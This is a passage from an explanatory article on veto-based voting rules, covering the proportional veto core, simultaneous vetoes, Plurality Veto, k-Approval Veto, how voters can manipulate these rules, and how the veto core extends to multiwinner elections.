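Strategic voting does not take the result outside the core, either. *A Note on Rules Achieving Optimal Metric Distortion* (2023) reports that an option is in the proportional veto core if and only if honest voters using Moulin's tokens could choose it by voting in some order. When each voter has one veto and there is one more option than voters, strategic voters choose what honest voters would choose in the reversed order, so the result is still in the core. The order still determines which member of the core wins. In the two-voter example, the core contains both a and b, and whoever goes first gets their favourite if both think ahead.

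### Vetoing at the same time

In *Voting by Simultaneous Vetoes*, Kirneva and Núñez (2021) have voters veto at the same time instead of in turn. Each voter submits a list of options to veto, and a lottery chooses from whatever is left. With m options, the voters have m − 1 vetoes between them, so at least one option always survives.

In equilibrium, no two voters veto the same option, because either of them could instead veto another option they dislike, removing it from the lottery. Exactly one option therefore survives. Kirneva and Núñez prove that the possible winners are exactly those that honest voters could reach by taking turns vetoing in some order.

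Such an equilibrium is also *coalition-proof*, meaning that no group has a profitable deviation that its own members would stick to. To get a different option y, a group would need the voter who is vetoing y, but that voter prefers the current winner and won't join. A group could get a lottery only if a member wasted a veto, and that member would then want to use it differently.

Whether groups of every size can share blocking power depends on a balance of power between each group and its opponents. Kirneva and Núñez study a broad class of procedures that always choose efficiently and whose equilibria are all coalition-proof. They show that in these procedures, the number of options a group can exclude and the number everyone else can exclude must add up to m − 1, where m is the total number of options. Keiding and Peleg had found a similar condition: if a coalition cannot force the outcome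 into a set of options B, the other voters must be able to keep it out of B. This condition extends the idea of a strong game, in which one side wins however the voters are split in two.

The theorem covers only equilibria, and voters may fail to reach one. In the two-voter example, each voter would like the other to veto c. If voter 1 vetoes b and voter 2 vetoes a, c wins, which is the worst result for both. Kirneva and Núñez assume that voters know each other's preferences, an assumption they consider reasonable for small committees.

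### What protecting minorities costs

In the 60–40 example, 60 people get their second choice instead of their first so that 40 can avoid their last. Ianovski and Kondratev discuss a similar split and argue that the right answer depends on what the group is choosing. A president would find it hard to govern if 60% of the public preferred another candidate. But a meeting time that suits only the 60 will keep the other 40 away, and a peace settlement that the 40 find intolerable is unlikely to stop the fighting.

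Kondratev and Ianovski (2024), in *Veto Core Consistent Preference Aggregation*, give an example in which the core contains only a:

| Voter | Ranking, from best to worst |
|---|---|
| 1 | c, b, d, e, a, f |
| 2 | c, b, f, a, d, e |
| 3 | c, f, d, e, a, b |
| 4 and 5 | b, f, a, d, e, c |

With five voters and six options, each voter can exclude one option. These individual vetoes remove b, c, e and f, and voters 2, 4 and 5 together block d, which leaves a as the winner. No voter ranks a first or second, although a majority ranks c first and four of the five voters rank b first or second. Kondratev and Ianovski use this example to prove that no rule that always chooses from the core can also always choose a majority's favourite.

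They defend the result with cases in which one strong objection should be enough. If the voters are tests of how healthy a food is, good scores for protein and vitamins do not make up for mercury. If the options are environmental treaties that countries are free to reject, the two diplomats who rank c last will leave without signing it. Researchers have used the proportional veto core to compare sites for a wind farm and ways of disposing of spent nuclear fuel.

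Voters can also use vetoes to reject everything except an option that few people like. In an example from Kirneva and Núñez, three voters each have one veto and rank four options, from best to worst, as a, b, d, c; c, a, d, b; and b, c, d, a. Options a, b and c each come last for somebody, so d wins in every equilibrium. Yet two of the three voters prefer a to d, two prefer b to d, and two prefer c to d. If each step in rank is worth the same to a voter, all three would be better off drawing lots among a, b and c.

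Vetoes based on rankings also don't reflect how much people care. Suppose 100 people are choosing one of ten sites for a clinic. One site is in a town where 89 of them live. The other 11 live a mile down the road, and the remaining nine sites are just under a mile beyond them. The 11 rank the town last because it is a few yards farther from them than the other sites, and 11 voters are enough to exclude one of ten options. The 89 must then travel almost two miles each, which raises total travel from 11 miles to about 188.

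Economists and computer scientists measure this kind of loss by *metric distortion*, the largest possible ratio between the total distance to the chosen option and the smallest possible total. In 2022 Kizilkaya and Kempe introduced a rule called Plurality Veto that keeps this ratio to at most 3, the lowest limit that any rule can guarantee using only rankings and no lottery. Each option starts with one point for every voter who ranks it first. Voters then take turns removing one point from the option they like least among those with points left, and the last option with points wins. The town site starts with at least 89 points and the 11 can remove only 11 of them, so it wins.

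*k-Approval Veto* (2025) connects the two approaches. Each option starts with a point for every voter who ranks it among their top k, and each voter has k vetoes. The rule is Plurality Veto when k = 1, and all options start equal when k = m, as in Moulin's core. In the 60–40 example, a wins if k is 1, because b starts with no points. If k is 2, b starts with 100 points, a with 60 and c with 40, and b wins. So k determines how far the rule protects the 40 voters when the 60 prefer a different result.

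### Lies and unwanted options

A *pessimist*, who judges a set of options by its worst member, can sometimes gain by lying about their ranking. When voter 1 ranks the options a, b, c and voter 2 ranks them b, a, c, the core is {a, b}. If voter 1 instead reports a, c, b, they veto b while voter 2 still vetoes c, so the core shrinks to {a}. This is an improvement for voter 1 even by Kelly's cautious standard.

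Ianovski and Kondratev show that, given the other ballots, a computer can quickly find such a lie whenever one exists. They know of no case in which an optimist, who judges a set by its best member, can gain by lying, and they suspect that there is none.

It may be easier to manipulate the list of options. Suppose someone adds a fourth option to the 60–40 example and everyone ranks it last. The 40 can still exclude only one option, but to block a they would now have to exclude both a and the new option, so a returns to the core. Adding a second unpopular option brings c back as well. Under veto by consumption, b still wins because everyone eats the unpopular options first.

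Kondratev and Ianovski also show that, with both the core and veto by consumption, extra support never harms an option. Several well-known rules that eliminate options in rounds lack this property.

### Choosing several options

*Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) applies the proportional veto to the search for a statement that a divided group can accept when there are too many possible statements to list. *Proportional Representation for Almost-Solid Coalitions and the Proportional Veto Core for Rankings* (2026) extends the proportional veto core to rules that produce a ranking.

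*Veto Proportionality in Multiwinner Voting with Ranked Preferences* (Aziz, Guo and Lederer, 2026) considers votes that choose several options at once. Most work on proportional representation asks whether each group of voters gets enough of what it likes. That suits a buffet, where people can ignore dishes they dislike. But if a university department adopts ten binding rules for supervising doctoral students, everyone has to follow all ten, so it may matter more that no group has to accept too many rules it opposes.

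Under this version of the core, a group can limit how many options from a disliked set the committee contains. Suppose the department will adopt two of five options, and more than half of its members rank y₁ and y₂ above x₁ and x₂. These members have enough power to exclude two of the five. They can veto the fifth option and either x₁ or x₂, so they can prevent the department from adopting both x₁ and x₂.

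Aziz and colleagues prove that some selection always meets all such demands. One way to find such a selection is to choose a member of the ordinary veto core, remove it from the ballots, and repeat until enough options have been chosen. Another is to reverse every ballot and use the single transferable vote, a method of proportional representation, to elect the options to leave out. Checking whether a given selection meets the demands is harder, because no method can do it quickly in every case unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.
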